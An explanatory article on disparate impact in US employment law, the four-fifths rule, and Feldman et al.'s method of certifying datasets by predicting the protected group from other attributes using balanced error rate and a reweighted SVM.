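# Disparate impact in datasets: the likelihood-ratio test and the repair method of Feldman et al. (2015)

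## Disparate impact in American law and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact is a doctrine of American civil rights law under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. The doctrine developed through disputes over hiring, and federal agencies later added a rough numerical guide, the four-fifths rule. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014; final version 2015) turns that guide into a measure that can be calculated from a dataset. The paper offers a test for whether any decision procedure trained on the data could violate the four-fifths rule, and a method for altering the data so that none could.

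### Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break that law without intending to discriminate.

The Duke Power Company ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, where 14 of the 95 employees were Black. Until 1965 the company openly restricted its Black workers to Labor, one of the plant's five departments, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four. Since 1955 it had also required new hires in every department except Labor to have a high school diploma. When it dropped the racial restriction in 1965, it extended the diploma requirement to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On July 2 of that year, the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring new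 employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests in addition to having a diploma. That September it let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed a general intelligence test and a test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

Although these requirements applied to everyone, Black candidates were less likely to meet them. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court had no test pass rates from the plant itself and cited a different case, in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the same two tests. The Court attributed the gap to the inferior education that Black people had long received in segregated schools.

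Thirteen of the Black employees sued, and they lost on this point in the lower courts. The Court of Appeals found that the company had adopted the diploma and test requirements without a discriminatory purpose, and concluded that the requirements were therefore lawful. The Supreme Court accepted the finding about purpose, though the date the tests were introduced might make a reader doubt it. The Court also noted in the company's favour that it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The justices still ruled for the workers, without dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had directed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Even an employer with good intentions could be preserving the effects of earlier discrimination.

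Once the question of intent was settled, the case depended on whether the requirements were related to the work. The company had never seriously studied this. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would generally improve the quality of the workforce. But white employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule were doing their jobs satisfactorily and winning promotions. The company also pointed to a clause in Title VII that permits professionally developed ability tests. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, read that clause as covering only job-related tests, and the Court agreed.

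The Court did not hold that unequal results are unlawful in themselves. It said that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and had outlawed preference for any group, "minority or majority". Duke Power could have kept its tests, whatever the pass rates, if it had shown that they measured the ability to run a coal-fired plant.

### Disparate treatment

Duke Power's conduct before 1965 was disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. To win a disparate treatment case, a plaintiff has to show that race, sex or another protected characteristic was a reason for the decision. A plaintiff alleging disparate impact does not have to show this.

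Feldman and colleagues describe disparate treatment as intended discrimination and disparate impact as unintended discrimination. This is roughly right but can mislead, because disparate treatment does not require ill will. An employer who adds points to Black applicants' scores to make up for bad schools is treating people differently because of race, even if the motive is kind. An employer who tries to correct a disparate impact can therefore commit disparate treatment, which is roughly what the Supreme Court found in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). This risk is directly relevant to any method that alters data group by group.

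### The three steps of a Title VII case

For twenty years the doctrine rested on court decisions alone. In 1989, the Supreme Court ruled in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* that employers no longer had to prove a business justification and only had to produce some evidence of one. Congress overturned that change in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote the doctrine into the statute. Subsection (k) of the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* section now lists the steps of a disparate impact case.

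The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice of the employer causes a disparity between groups. The proof is usually statistical, and the employer can criticise the statistics, according to HR-Guide's *EEO*, a reference page for personnel managers. In *Griggs*, much of the proof came from census figures.

If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer must then prove business necessity, meaning that the practice is needed and job-related for the position in question. Duke Power failed to prove this.

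An employer who does prove it can still lose if the plaintiff shows a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. Suppose Duke Power had proved that its operators needed to read technical manuals and that a diploma was decent evidence that they could. The workers might have proposed a short reading test based on the manuals, if more Black applicants could pass it than held diplomas.

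Hiring statistics matter mainly in the first of these steps. They cannot by themselves show whether a practice is necessary, but they matter again in the third step, which requires comparing the disparities that two practices produce.

### The four-fifths rule

Congress never specified how large a disparity must be to matter legally, and the agencies that enforced the law wanted a standard. A panel of professionals advising the State of California had devised an 80% test in 1971. The EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978; 29 C.F.R. § 1607.4(D)).

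A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, such as a job offer or a promotion. Under the rule, the agencies compare each group's rate with the highest group's rate. If it is less than four-fifths of that rate, they will "generally" regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a substantial disparity in selection. They generally will not regard a difference as evidence of adverse impact if the group's rate is more than four-fifths of the highest.

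Suppose an employer hires 25% of its minority applicants and 40% of its majority applicants. The selection ratio, which is the minority's rate divided by the majority's, is

0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625

and that is well under 0.8. To reach the threshold with the majority's rate unchanged, the employer would have had to hire 32% of the minority applicants, since 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. The National Law Review does the same sum for the diploma requirement in *Griggs*: 12% over 34% comes to about 0.35.

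The word "generally" matters because the same paragraph of the Guidelines adds several provisos. Under one of them, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Suppose the employer in the example had only fourteen applicants and hired one of four from the minority and four of ten from the majority. The ratio would still be 0.625, but one more minority hire would have raised that group's rate to 50%, above the majority's 40%. With numbers this small, the agencies may consider the procedure's results over a longer period or in similar circumstances elsewhere.

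Under another proviso in the Guidelines, a difference too small to fail the four-fifths test may still amount to adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A large employer might hire 5,000 of 10,000 majority applicants and 4,250 of 10,000 minority applicants. The ratio of the two hiring rates is 0.85, which passes, but chance would almost never produce a gap of 750 people in pools of that size. The Guidelines contain no formula for deciding whether the gap also matters in practice, so that is a question of judgement.

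Two more provisos concern who applies. An employer that has discouraged one group from applying may still be found to have caused a disparate impact, even if its ratio is above four-fifths. A low ratio may not be treated as evidence of disparate impact if special recruiting has brought in minority applicants who are unlike the usual pool.

The EEOC and its partner agencies look first at the whole selection process, which they call the "bottom line". If it shows no adverse impact, they do not usually examine the separate tests and interviews. They expect employers to keep records of results by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer has not kept these records and a group is already underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

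If a procedure has an adverse impact, the agencies treat it as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or met the Guidelines' other conditions. An employer can validate a test, for example, by showing with data that its scores predict important elements of job performance, or by showing that its content is a fair sample of the job. The employer is also supposed to look for equally valid procedures with less adverse impact as part of the validation study. This is a heavier duty than the statute imposes, because in court the plaintiff has to find the alternative.

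The four-fifths rule is a guide to when officials should investigate. The Supreme Court has resisted any "rigid mathematical formula" for disparate impact, as Feldman and colleagues note, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Feldman and colleagues kept the rule's threshold but left out its provisos. They acknowledge in a footnote that their definition does not consider statistical significance or any population beyond the dataset.

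### Why algorithms raise the question again

Many employers now pass applications through software that scores or ranks people, often using a model fitted to records of earlier applicants. The same law covers these tools. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) was a guidance document on how existing requirements may apply to them, and the National Law Review (2026) notes that the Guidelines' definition of a "selection procedure" is broad enough to include them. The practice that causes a disparity is harder to find in such software than it was at Duke Power, where anyone could read the diploma rule and see what it required.

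Deleting the race column before fitting a model does little to prevent disparate impact, because other columns carry information about race. In the United States, race is correlated with where people live and what schooling they had. An attribute that stands in for a protected one is called a proxy. The diploma was a proxy in North Carolina in 1960, when 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had one. In a group with equal numbers of white and Black men, the chance that a man with a diploma was white would be 34 / (34 + 12), or about 74%, and the chance that a man without one was Black would be about 57%. A single attribute therefore gives only a loose guess about race, but a model can combine dozens of attributes into a much better one.

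This can happen without anyone intending it. Fitting a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the recorded decisions as closely as possible. If the managers who made those decisions favoured white applicants, weights that track race will match the record better, and the fitting procedure will reach them through proxies for race. Feldman and colleagues expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because better algorithms detect fainter dependencies among the attributes.

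They also say that it makes no functional difference whether an employer uses race itself or proxies with the same effect, and they call this the core message of *Griggs*. That is right about outcomes but goes too far as a reading of the case. An employer who uses race itself has committed disparate treatment, while one who uses a proxy may have a defence if the proxy is also a good measure of ability to do the job.

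The problem is worse when the owner of a model refuses to disclose it because it is valuable or because a vendor controls it, though disclosure might not help a court much. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that AI screening systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. A rejected applicant will then struggle to identify which practice caused the harm. The employer is in a slightly better position because it can try to show that the scores predict performance even if it cannot explain them.

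Feldman et al. (2015) examine the data rather than the algorithm. In their setup, Alice is an employer whose algorithm makes yes-or-no decisions about people. Her data contain a protected attribute, X, which she may not use, and other attributes, Y, which she says are all she uses. Bob has to check whether her decisions leave her open to a claim of disparate impact, but he cannot see the algorithm. Feldman et al. assume that Alice is telling the truth about not using X, and admit that a lie would be much harder to detect.

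Bob therefore tries to predict X from Y. If he cannot, no algorithm that uses only Y should be able to select the two groups at very different rates, because its decisions would then predict X. If 34% of both white and Black men in North Carolina had held diplomas, a diploma rule would have let through equal shares of each group, regardless of Duke Power's intent. A dataset that passes Bob's check receives what Feldman et al. call certification, a declaration that no classifier (a procedure that sorts people into classes, here yes and no) using its unprotected attributes would have a selection ratio at or below 0.8. Alice can keep her algorithm secret, but she must include race in the data she gives Bob, because he needs to know each person's group to test whether the other columns predict it.

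## The four-fifths rule written as a likelihood ratio

Bob's check depends on the idea that if an employer selects two groups at very different rates, its decisions help predict who belongs to which group. In medicine, the positive likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how strongly a positive test result indicates disease. Feldman and colleagues rewrite the four-fifths rule in terms of this ratio, so they can treat a question about discrimination as a question about how well a classifier predicts group membership.

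### Likelihood ratios in medicine

Suppose a clinic tries a blood test on 100 people who have a disease and 200 who do not. The test comes back positive for 80 of the 100 sick people, so its sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, is 0.80. It comes back negative for 180 of the 200 healthy people, so its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is 0.90. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, define the same two quantities for any classifier and also call them the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

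The positive likelihood ratio, or LR+, combines the two:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80 / 0.10 = 8

The bottom of the fraction is the share of healthy people who test positive. An LR+ of 8 means that a positive result is eight times as common among the sick as among the healthy. If a doctor puts the odds that a patient has the disease at 1 to 4 before the test, a positive result multiplies them by 8, making them 2 to 1. If the LR+ is 1, a positive result is useless because it leaves the odds unchanged.

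### Hiring as a test for group membership

Now take an employer with 1,000 applicants.

| | Minority (X = 0) | Majority (X = 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 100 | 240 | 340 |
| Rejected | 300 | 360 | 660 |
| Applicants | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The employer is presumably trying to find good workers. Feldman and colleagues set that aside and treat its decision as a diagnostic test for belonging to the majority, with a job offer as the positive result. The sensitivity of this odd test is the share of majority applicants who get a job, 240 / 600 = 0.40. Its specificity is the share of minority applicants who do not, 300 / 400 = 0.75. So

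LR+ = 0.40 / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6

The same thing works for any table. Sensitivity is the majority's selection rate, π1. Specificity is the minority's rejection rate, which is 1 − π0. Substituting gives

LR+ = π1 / (1 − (1 − π0)) = π1 / π0

which is the selection ratio turned upside down. Here the selection ratio is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, and 1 / 0.625 = 1.6. A selection ratio below 0.8 is the same thing as an LR+ above 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so this employer breaks the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

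As in medical testing, multiplying the odds before a result by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that a randomly chosen applicant belongs to the majority are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Among the people hired, the odds are 240 to 100, or 2.4, which is 1.5 times the likelihood ratio of 1.6.

Feldman and colleagues stress that they call the majority "positive" for "notational convenience only". If the minority were the positive group instead, the likelihood ratio would be 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, which is the selection ratio. They chose their labels so that "error" would have an intuitive meaning. The errors in this test are the minority applicants who got jobs and the majority applicants who did not. A decision that makes many such errors is a poor predictor of group membership, which is desirable in this setting.

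Feldman and colleagues' two definitions differ only when the selection ratio is exactly 0.8, as it would be if the employer had hired 128 minority applicants. The first definition counts a ratio of 0.8 or less as disparate impact, but the restated version requires an LR+ above 1.25, and this employer's would be exactly 1.25. The EEOC's Guidelines match the restated version, because they require a rate "less than four-fifths" of the highest.

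### Why accuracy cannot express the rule

The usual measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. If we treat the employer's decision as a test for belonging to the majority, it correctly classifies the 240 majority applicants who were hired and the 300 minority applicants who were rejected. Its accuracy is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%.

Suppose the employer had instead hired 70% of each group. Counting majority hires and minority rejections as correct gives 420 + 120 = 540 correct answers, so accuracy is still 54%, but LR+ has fallen from 1.6 to 1 and the disparity is gone. Accuracy misses this change because it adds up correct answers from both groups, as Feldman and colleagues point out, while the four-fifths rule compares one group's hiring rate with the other's.

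Accuracy also depends on group sizes. With 100 minority and 900 majority applicants and the original hiring rates of 25% and 40%, the decision would be correct for 75 + 360 = 435 of the 1,000 applicants. Accuracy would drop to 43.5%, while LR+ would stay at 1.6.

Standard learning algorithms cannot optimise LR+ directly, so Feldman and colleagues use a related measure, the balanced error rate, for their test.

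### Selections and rejections

The selection ratio counts people who get the job. Counting the people who do not get it makes the same employer look much better. It rejected 60% of majority applicants and 75% of minority applicants, and

0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

which is exactly on the threshold and so not "less than four-fifths". Doctors would recognise this figure as the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which describes how much a negative result should change their minds.

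Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, also observe that swapping "yes" for "no" produces a different measure, but their formula for the swapped version is wrong. It gives the reciprocal of the original ratio, which would be 1.6 here. The correct value is the minority's rejection rate divided by the majority's, or 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25.

The selection ratio falls short of 1 by the gap π1 − π0 divided by π1, here 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. The rejection ratio falls short by the same gap divided by 1 − π0, here 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. Counting selections is therefore harsher whenever the two selection rates add up to less than 1, as they usually do when jobs are scarce. Counting rejections is harsher when the rates add up to more than 1, as they do when most people in each group pass. If at least 80% of the minority passes, the selection ratio cannot fall below 0.8,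 because the majority's rate cannot exceed 100%.

The choice between counting passes and counting failures mattered in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a decision by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a police department that tested officers' hair for cocaine. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets came back positive (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,835 tests on their white colleagues (just under 0.3%). The ratio of pass rates is 98.7% to 99.7%, or 0.99, which is well above four-fifths. But Black officers and cadets tested positive 4.7 times as often.

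The trial judge compared pass rates, and the department won. Califano and Kappelman (2012) quote his reasoning that the EEOC had written about "selection" rates rather than "exclusion" rates. They concluded that employers may get a better result by looking at the same data from another angle.

The appeals court set aside the judgment on this claim. It imagined a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers whose policy led it to fire 90 Black officers and no white ones. The policy would pass the four-fifths test because 82% of the Black officers would keep their jobs, compared with 100% of the white officers. The court thought comparing firing rates was also unreliable. If the department fired a single Black officer and nobody else, the white rate of zero would be less than four-fifths of the Black rate, and the policy would fail. The court noted that hiring raises the same problem,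 for instance when an employer considers only applicants who have never been convicted of a crime.

The trial judge's reading probably fits the wording of the Guidelines better, since "selection rate" most naturally means the rate at which people pass. But that wording works badly when nearly everyone passes. The appeals court avoided the choice by relying on statistical significance.

Someone has to decide which of a classifier's outputs counts as "yes". This is easy enough for a job offer, but less obvious for a model that flags a few applicants for rejection and sends everyone else to a human recruiter. The choice could determine whether the model satisfies the four-fifths rule.

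### Sample size and the absolute gap

The selection ratio does not account for sample size, even though one extra hire can reverse the result when there are few applicants. The First Circuit also criticized the four-fifths rule for this, noting that it does not distinguish between firing one of nine Black employees and firing 100 of 900, though the larger numbers are much better evidence that the disparity will persist.

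The ratio also does not show how many people a disparity affects. Selection rates of 2.5% and 4% give a ratio of 0.625, and so do rates of 50% and 80%. With 400 minority applicants, matching the majority's rate would take 6 more minority hires in the first case and 120 in the second. In the original table, it would take 60.

Combined with the problem of which outcome to count, this can lead the test to pass a more harmful policy and fail a less harmful one. The First Circuit's hypothetical firings pass, although 90 Black officers lose their jobs. The court compared them with a pay rise that went to 12 of 1,200 white officers and 3 of 500 Black officers. The rates are 1% and 0.6%, so the ratio is 0.6 and the pay rise fails, although giving it to two more Black officers would have made the rates equal.

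### The reference group

Feldman and colleagues always divide by the majority's selection rate, while the Guidelines divide by the highest group's rate. In the hiring table the majority has the highest rate, so the denominators are the same. If the employer instead hired 40% of the minority and 25% of the majority, Feldman and colleagues' ratio would be 1.6, which would raise no concern. The Guidelines' ratio would be 0.625, which is evidence of adverse impact against the majority.

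Watkins and Chen trace this difference to an unstated assumption that the largest group is also the most advantaged. They suggest a symmetrical version, which calculates the ratio in both directions and keeps the smaller result. To pass, the original ratio must then lie between 0.8 and 1.25. (They print the upper limit as 1 / (1 − 0.8), which is 5, but it should be 1 / 0.8.) They also worry that the legal significance of a symmetrical ratio is unclear, because it raises the question of reverse discrimination. But the Guidelines already apply the four-fifths rule to "any race, sex, or ethnic group", so on this point the symmetrical version is closer to the text than the original version.

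With more than two groups, Feldman and colleagues pick one as the default and compare each other group with it. Suppose 100 applicants from a third group join the 1,000 in the table, and the employer hires 55 of them. If the majority, with its 40% rate, is the default, the third group's ratio is 1.375 and the original minority's is still 0.625. Under the Guidelines, each group's rate is divided by the highest rate, which is now the third group's 55%. The minority's ratio falls to 0.45, and the majority's is 0.40 / 0.55, or 0.73, which is also below four-fifths. Watkins and Chen's version for several groups uses the same division and reports the lowest result, here 0.45.

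Feldman and colleagues concede that pairwise comparison ignores "zero-sum effects", where a job that goes to one group is no longer available to the others. They defend it by saying that lawyers currently think about discrimination two groups at a time.

Comparing groups one by one is at least better than pooling them. Suppose the 400 minority applicants in the table come from two groups of 200, and the employer hired 30 from the first and 70 from the second. Their ratios against the majority are 0.375 and 0.875, so the first group fares far worse than the pooled ratio of 0.625 suggests, while the second passes the four-fifths rule. Under the Guidelines, employers should keep separate records for Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and white applicants, which makes such differences visible. Feldman et al. merged Black and Hispanic candidates into a single non-white group in one of their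 experiments, on firefighters' promotion exams.

### Other measures of disparity

The selection ratio was one of several measures already in use when Feldman and colleagues used it. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) defined a collection of these measures, all based on existing laws and calculated from a two-by-two table like the one above. *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi et al., 2012) examined how often such measures agree.

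The two most important alternative measures here are the difference in selection rates and the odds ratio. In the hiring example, the difference is 0.40 − 0.25, or 15 percentage points. The odds of getting the job are 240 to 360 for a majority applicant and 100 to 300 for a minority applicant, so the odds ratio is 2. The table below compares the hiring example with the Boston drug tests, where passing the test is the favourable outcome.

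| Measure | Hiring example | Boston drug tests |
|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio (minority / majority) | 0.625 | 0.99 |
| Rejection ratio (majority / minority) | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Difference in selection rates | 15 points | 1 point |
| Odds ratio (majority / minority) | 2.0 | 4.8 |

The hiring example is much worse than Boston by the selection ratio and the difference, but the reverse is true by the rejection ratio and the odds ratio.

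The clear advantage of the difference and the odds ratio is that it does not matter whether the analyst counts selections or rejections. The gap is 15 points either way, and the odds ratio only changes from 2 to 1/2. But the difference makes a fivefold disparity in a rare outcome look trivial, and the odds ratio is easy to misread. Here the odds ratio is 2, but majority applicants were 1.6 times as likely to be hired, not twice as likely.

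Legal systems use different measures. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, UK law mentions the difference, American courts mainly use the selection ratio, and the EU Court of Justice has given more emphasis to the risk ratio, which is the protected group's rejection rate divided by everyone else's. In the hiring example, the risk ratio is 1.25. All these measures give the same result on whether the protected group is doing worse, but they differ on how much worse, so the choice of measure affects which cases an investigator with limited time will look at.

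Pedreschi and colleagues tested how much these measures differ in practice, using the German Credit dataset of 1,000 bank customers rated as good or bad credit risks. They used a program to find situations in which a protected group, such as foreign workers or older people, did worse than others in the same circumstances. They then compared the 1,000 worst situations according to each measure. Of the pairs of these measures they compared, the risk ratio and the selection ratio had the least overlap. An investigator who ranked cases by the selection ratio would have missed one in which the protected group's refusal rate was 7.8 times the other group's, and would have included one in which it was only 1.24 times as high. The odds ratio was a much better substitute for the risk ratio, and the most serious case it missed had a risk ratio of about 2.5.

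The dataset is small, and a situation could qualify with as few as 20 records, so some of the extreme ratios may be noise. The disagreement also appears in the hiring and Boston figures, which involve much larger numbers, so it is not noise.

Pedreschi and colleagues also studied measures that compare the protected group with all applicants. In the hiring example, the overall selection rate is 34%, so the minority's ratio becomes 0.25 / 0.34, or about 0.74. This indicates a smaller disparity than 0.625 because the minority's low rate pulls down the overall rate.

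Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that this line of work had already examined the 80% rule as one of a larger class of measures. The 2009 paper also assessed the statistical significance of its measures, which Feldman and colleagues' definition does not do. They added an interpretation of the ratio as a measure of how well a decision predicts group membership.

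## Testing a dataset by trying to predict the protected group

Bob checks Alice's data by trying to predict each person's group from the other columns. To turn this into a test, he needs a way to score his predictions and a threshold for the score.

### The balanced error rate

Feldman and colleagues score Bob's predictor by its balanced error rate (BER), which standard learning methods can be adapted to minimise, unlike LR+. It is the plain average of the predictor's error rates on the two groups:

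BER = (share of the majority it calls minority + share of the minority it calls majority) / 2

The employer hired 240 of 600 majority applicants and 100 of 400 minority applicants. If Bob guesses that everyone hired is from the majority and everyone rejected is from the minority, he is wrong about 360 of the 600 majority applicants and 100 of the 400 minority applicants. His BER is (0.60 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.425.

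Each group counts for half of the BER, whatever its size. In a pool of 900 majority and 100 minority applicants, Bob could predict that everyone is in the majority and be right 90% of the time, but his BER would be (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as for a coin toss. A perfect predictor has a BER of 0. The best predictor never has a BER above 0.5, because Bob could swap the answers of any predictor that did and get a BER below 0.5.

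When Bob's guesses simply copy a hiring decision, his two error rates are 1 − π1 and π0, so

BER = (1 + π0 − π1) / 2

The BER therefore depends only on the gap between the selection rates. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) expresses the same relationship as gap = 1 − 2 × BER. The four-fifths rule uses the ratio of these rates, however, and the same gap can correspond to very different ratios. Converting between the gap and the ratio also requires the minority's selection rate.

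### The theorem

Feldman and colleagues call X "ε-predictable" from Y if some predictor has a BER of ε or less. They state in Theorem 4.1 that a dataset is (1/2 − β/8)-predictable if and only if it admits disparate impact, meaning a selection ratio of 0.8 or less. Here β is the share of the minority that receives the favourable decision, the same quantity as π0.

The proof is easiest to follow in a unit square, with π0 on the horizontal axis and π1 on the vertical axis. Each decision rule is a point in the square, and the employer's rule described above is at (0.25, 0.40).

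Rules with the same selection ratio lie on a straight line through the origin. For a ratio of 0.8, the line is π1 = π0 / 0.8 = 1.25 × π0, and rules on or above it have disparate impact.

The BER depends only on the gap between π1 and π0, so rules with the same BER lie on a line of slope 1, given by π1 = π0 + 1 − 2 × BER. The square's diagonal is the line for a BER of 0.5, and higher lines have lower BERs.

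Now fix the minority's selection rate at β and go straight up the square. The path crosses the 0.8 line at the point (β, 1.25β), where

BER = (1 + β − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

Among rules that select a share β of the minority, both the selection ratio and the BER fall as the majority's selection rate rises. So the rules with a ratio of 0.8 or less are exactly those with a BER of 1/2 − β/8 or less.

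The last step is to turn decisions into predictions and back. If a decision rule has disparate impact, Bob can guess "majority" for everyone who gets a yes and "minority" for everyone who gets a no, and his predictor will have a BER at or below the threshold. Conversely, suppose Bob has a predictor with a BER that low, where β is the share of the minority it wrongly classifies as majority. Alice could say yes to everyone it classifies as majority and no to everyone else, and her rule would have disparate impact. The proof only requires that such a rule exist, even if it would be an unreasonable way to hire people.

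For the employer in the example, β is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.5 − 0.25/8, or about 0.469. The BER of 0.425 is below the threshold, as expected with a selection ratio of 0.625. If the employer had hired 128 minority applicants, the ratio would be exactly 0.8, and the BER and the threshold would both be 0.46.

The argument works for any cut-off τ, not only 0.8. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) prove the general result in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, with a threshold of 1/2 − (β/2)(1/τ − 1). At a stricter cut-off of 0.9, the employer's threshold would rise to about 0.486.

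### How the threshold moves with the minority's selection rate

There is no single BER that separates safe datasets from unsafe ones, because the threshold depends on β.

| Minority's selection rate (β) | Majority's rate at a ratio of 0.8 | Gap | BER threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 1 point | 0.495 |
| 20% | 25% | 5 points | 0.475 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | 0.45 |
| 80% | 100% | 20 points | 0.40 |

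The top row shows that an employer who hires very few people can break the four-fifths rule even though its decisions are almost no help in predicting the average applicant's group. Bob would struggle to detect this, because he would have to tell a BER of 0.495 from one of 0.5, and with 500 people in each group, chance alone can move his measurement by more than 0.005.

Feldman and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants whom it does not hire, which lowers β. This tactic works less well than they suggest. Suppose the employer in the example interviewed 600 more minority applicants and hired none of them. β would fall from 0.25 to 0.10, but the selection ratio would fall to 0.25 and the BER to 0.35, making the disparity easier to detect. A low β hides a disparity only if the majority's selection rate is low too.

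The dependence on β comes from weighting the two error rates equally, and Menon and Williamson found that unequal weights remove it. If the minority's error rate counts for 5/9 of the score and the majority's for 4/9, the selection ratio is below 0.8 exactly when the weighted error is below 4/9, whatever β is. The employer's weighted error is 5/9 × 0.25 + 4/9 × 0.60, or about 0.41, which is below 4/9 (about 0.44). Standard learning methods can minimise this score too, so Feldman et al. did not have to choose BER to get a trainable measure.

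Because BER is an average, it can also miss small pockets of people. Suppose 2% of the majority and nobody in the minority belong to a certain golf club. Predicting race from that column gives a BER of 0.49, yet an employer who hired only club members would have a selection ratio of zero. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for lenders that looks for such pockets. It divides a column's values into regions and flags the column if a group is concentrated in any one of them. It measures concentration with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of the group that falls in the region divided by the share of everyone else who does. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, is concerned with disparate treatment through proxies and tests one column at a time. Bob's predictor uses all the columns together. This matters because a combination of columns, such as someone's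 browsing history, can reveal gender, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out.

### The certification procedure

Bob's procedure has four steps:

1. Train a predictor of X from Y, weighted so that it minimises BER.
2. Measure its BER.
3. Take β from the decisions recorded in the data and calculate 1/2 − β/8.
4. Certify the dataset if the BER is higher than this threshold.

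Suppose Duke Power's dataset had only one column, whether a man had a high school diploma, with the same rates as North Carolina as a whole. Bob's best predictor would classify men with diplomas as white and men without them as Black. It would misclassify 66% of white men and 12% of Black men, for a BER of 0.39. If the company selected everyone with a diploma, β would be 0.12 and the threshold would be 0.485. Bob would refuse to certify the data because the BER is below the threshold.

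A refusal means that Bob cannot rule out a disparate impact, not that Alice has discriminated. She might use the columns in a way that selects both groups at similar rates.

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a set of Duke University lecture slides, reduces the procedure to estimating the predictability of X and the value of β, and comments, "That's a lot of estimation!" If Bob knows only a range for β, Feldman and colleagues advise him to use the lowest value, which gives the highest threshold and makes certification hardest. Even a perfect estimate of β describes the recorded decisions, not those a future algorithm will make, so the certificate strictly covers only rules that select at least a share β of the minority.

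### The reweighted support vector machine

For the first step, Feldman and colleagues adapt a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for sorting people or objects into two classes. A linear SVM multiplies each of a person's attributes by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the total is positive, it predicts one class, and if negative, the other. Training adjusts the weights to put people's totals on the correct side of zero by some margin. A total that is on the wrong side, or on the correct side but too close to zero, adds a penalty called the hinge loss, which grows with the total's distance from the margin on the correct side.

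An ordinary SVM counts everyone's penalty equally, so it mostly learns to get the larger group right. To balance the groups, Feldman and colleagues multiply each person's penalty by

n / (2 × number of people in that person's group)

where n is the number of people in the dataset. With 400 minority and 600 majority applicants, a minority applicant's penalty counts 1.25 times and a majority applicant's about 0.83 times. Each group then carries a total weight of 500.

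The hinge loss substitutes for the errors because minimising BER directly is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient way to do it for large datasets. The SVM with the smallest total penalty may therefore not have the lowest BER. A linear SVM is also limited to patterns that a weighted sum can express.

### Why a weak predictor gives false assurance

The theorem is about the best possible predictor, but Bob has only the one he trained. A coin toss has a BER of 0.5 on every dataset, so Bob would certify every dataset if he used one as his predictor. A low BER on people outside the training data is good evidence that the columns reveal group membership, but a high BER could mean either that they do not or that Bob failed to find the pattern.

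How low the BER can go depends on the data and not on the method. del Barrio and colleagues show that the lowest possible BER is

(1 − d) / 2

where d is the total variation distance between the groups. This is the largest difference that any yes-or-no question about the attributes can produce between the groups' shares of yes answers. In the diploma example d is 0.34 − 0.12 = 0.22, which gives the BER of 0.39 again.

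This is easy to work out with one column but hard with many, because Bob would need to know how common every combination of attributes is in each group. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, conclude that methods relying on a trained approximation to the best predictor cannot offer practical certificates. Their method sorts people into a limited number of cells and treats everyone in a cell alike. Counting each group's members in each cell then gives a high-confidence limit on how well any predictor could do.

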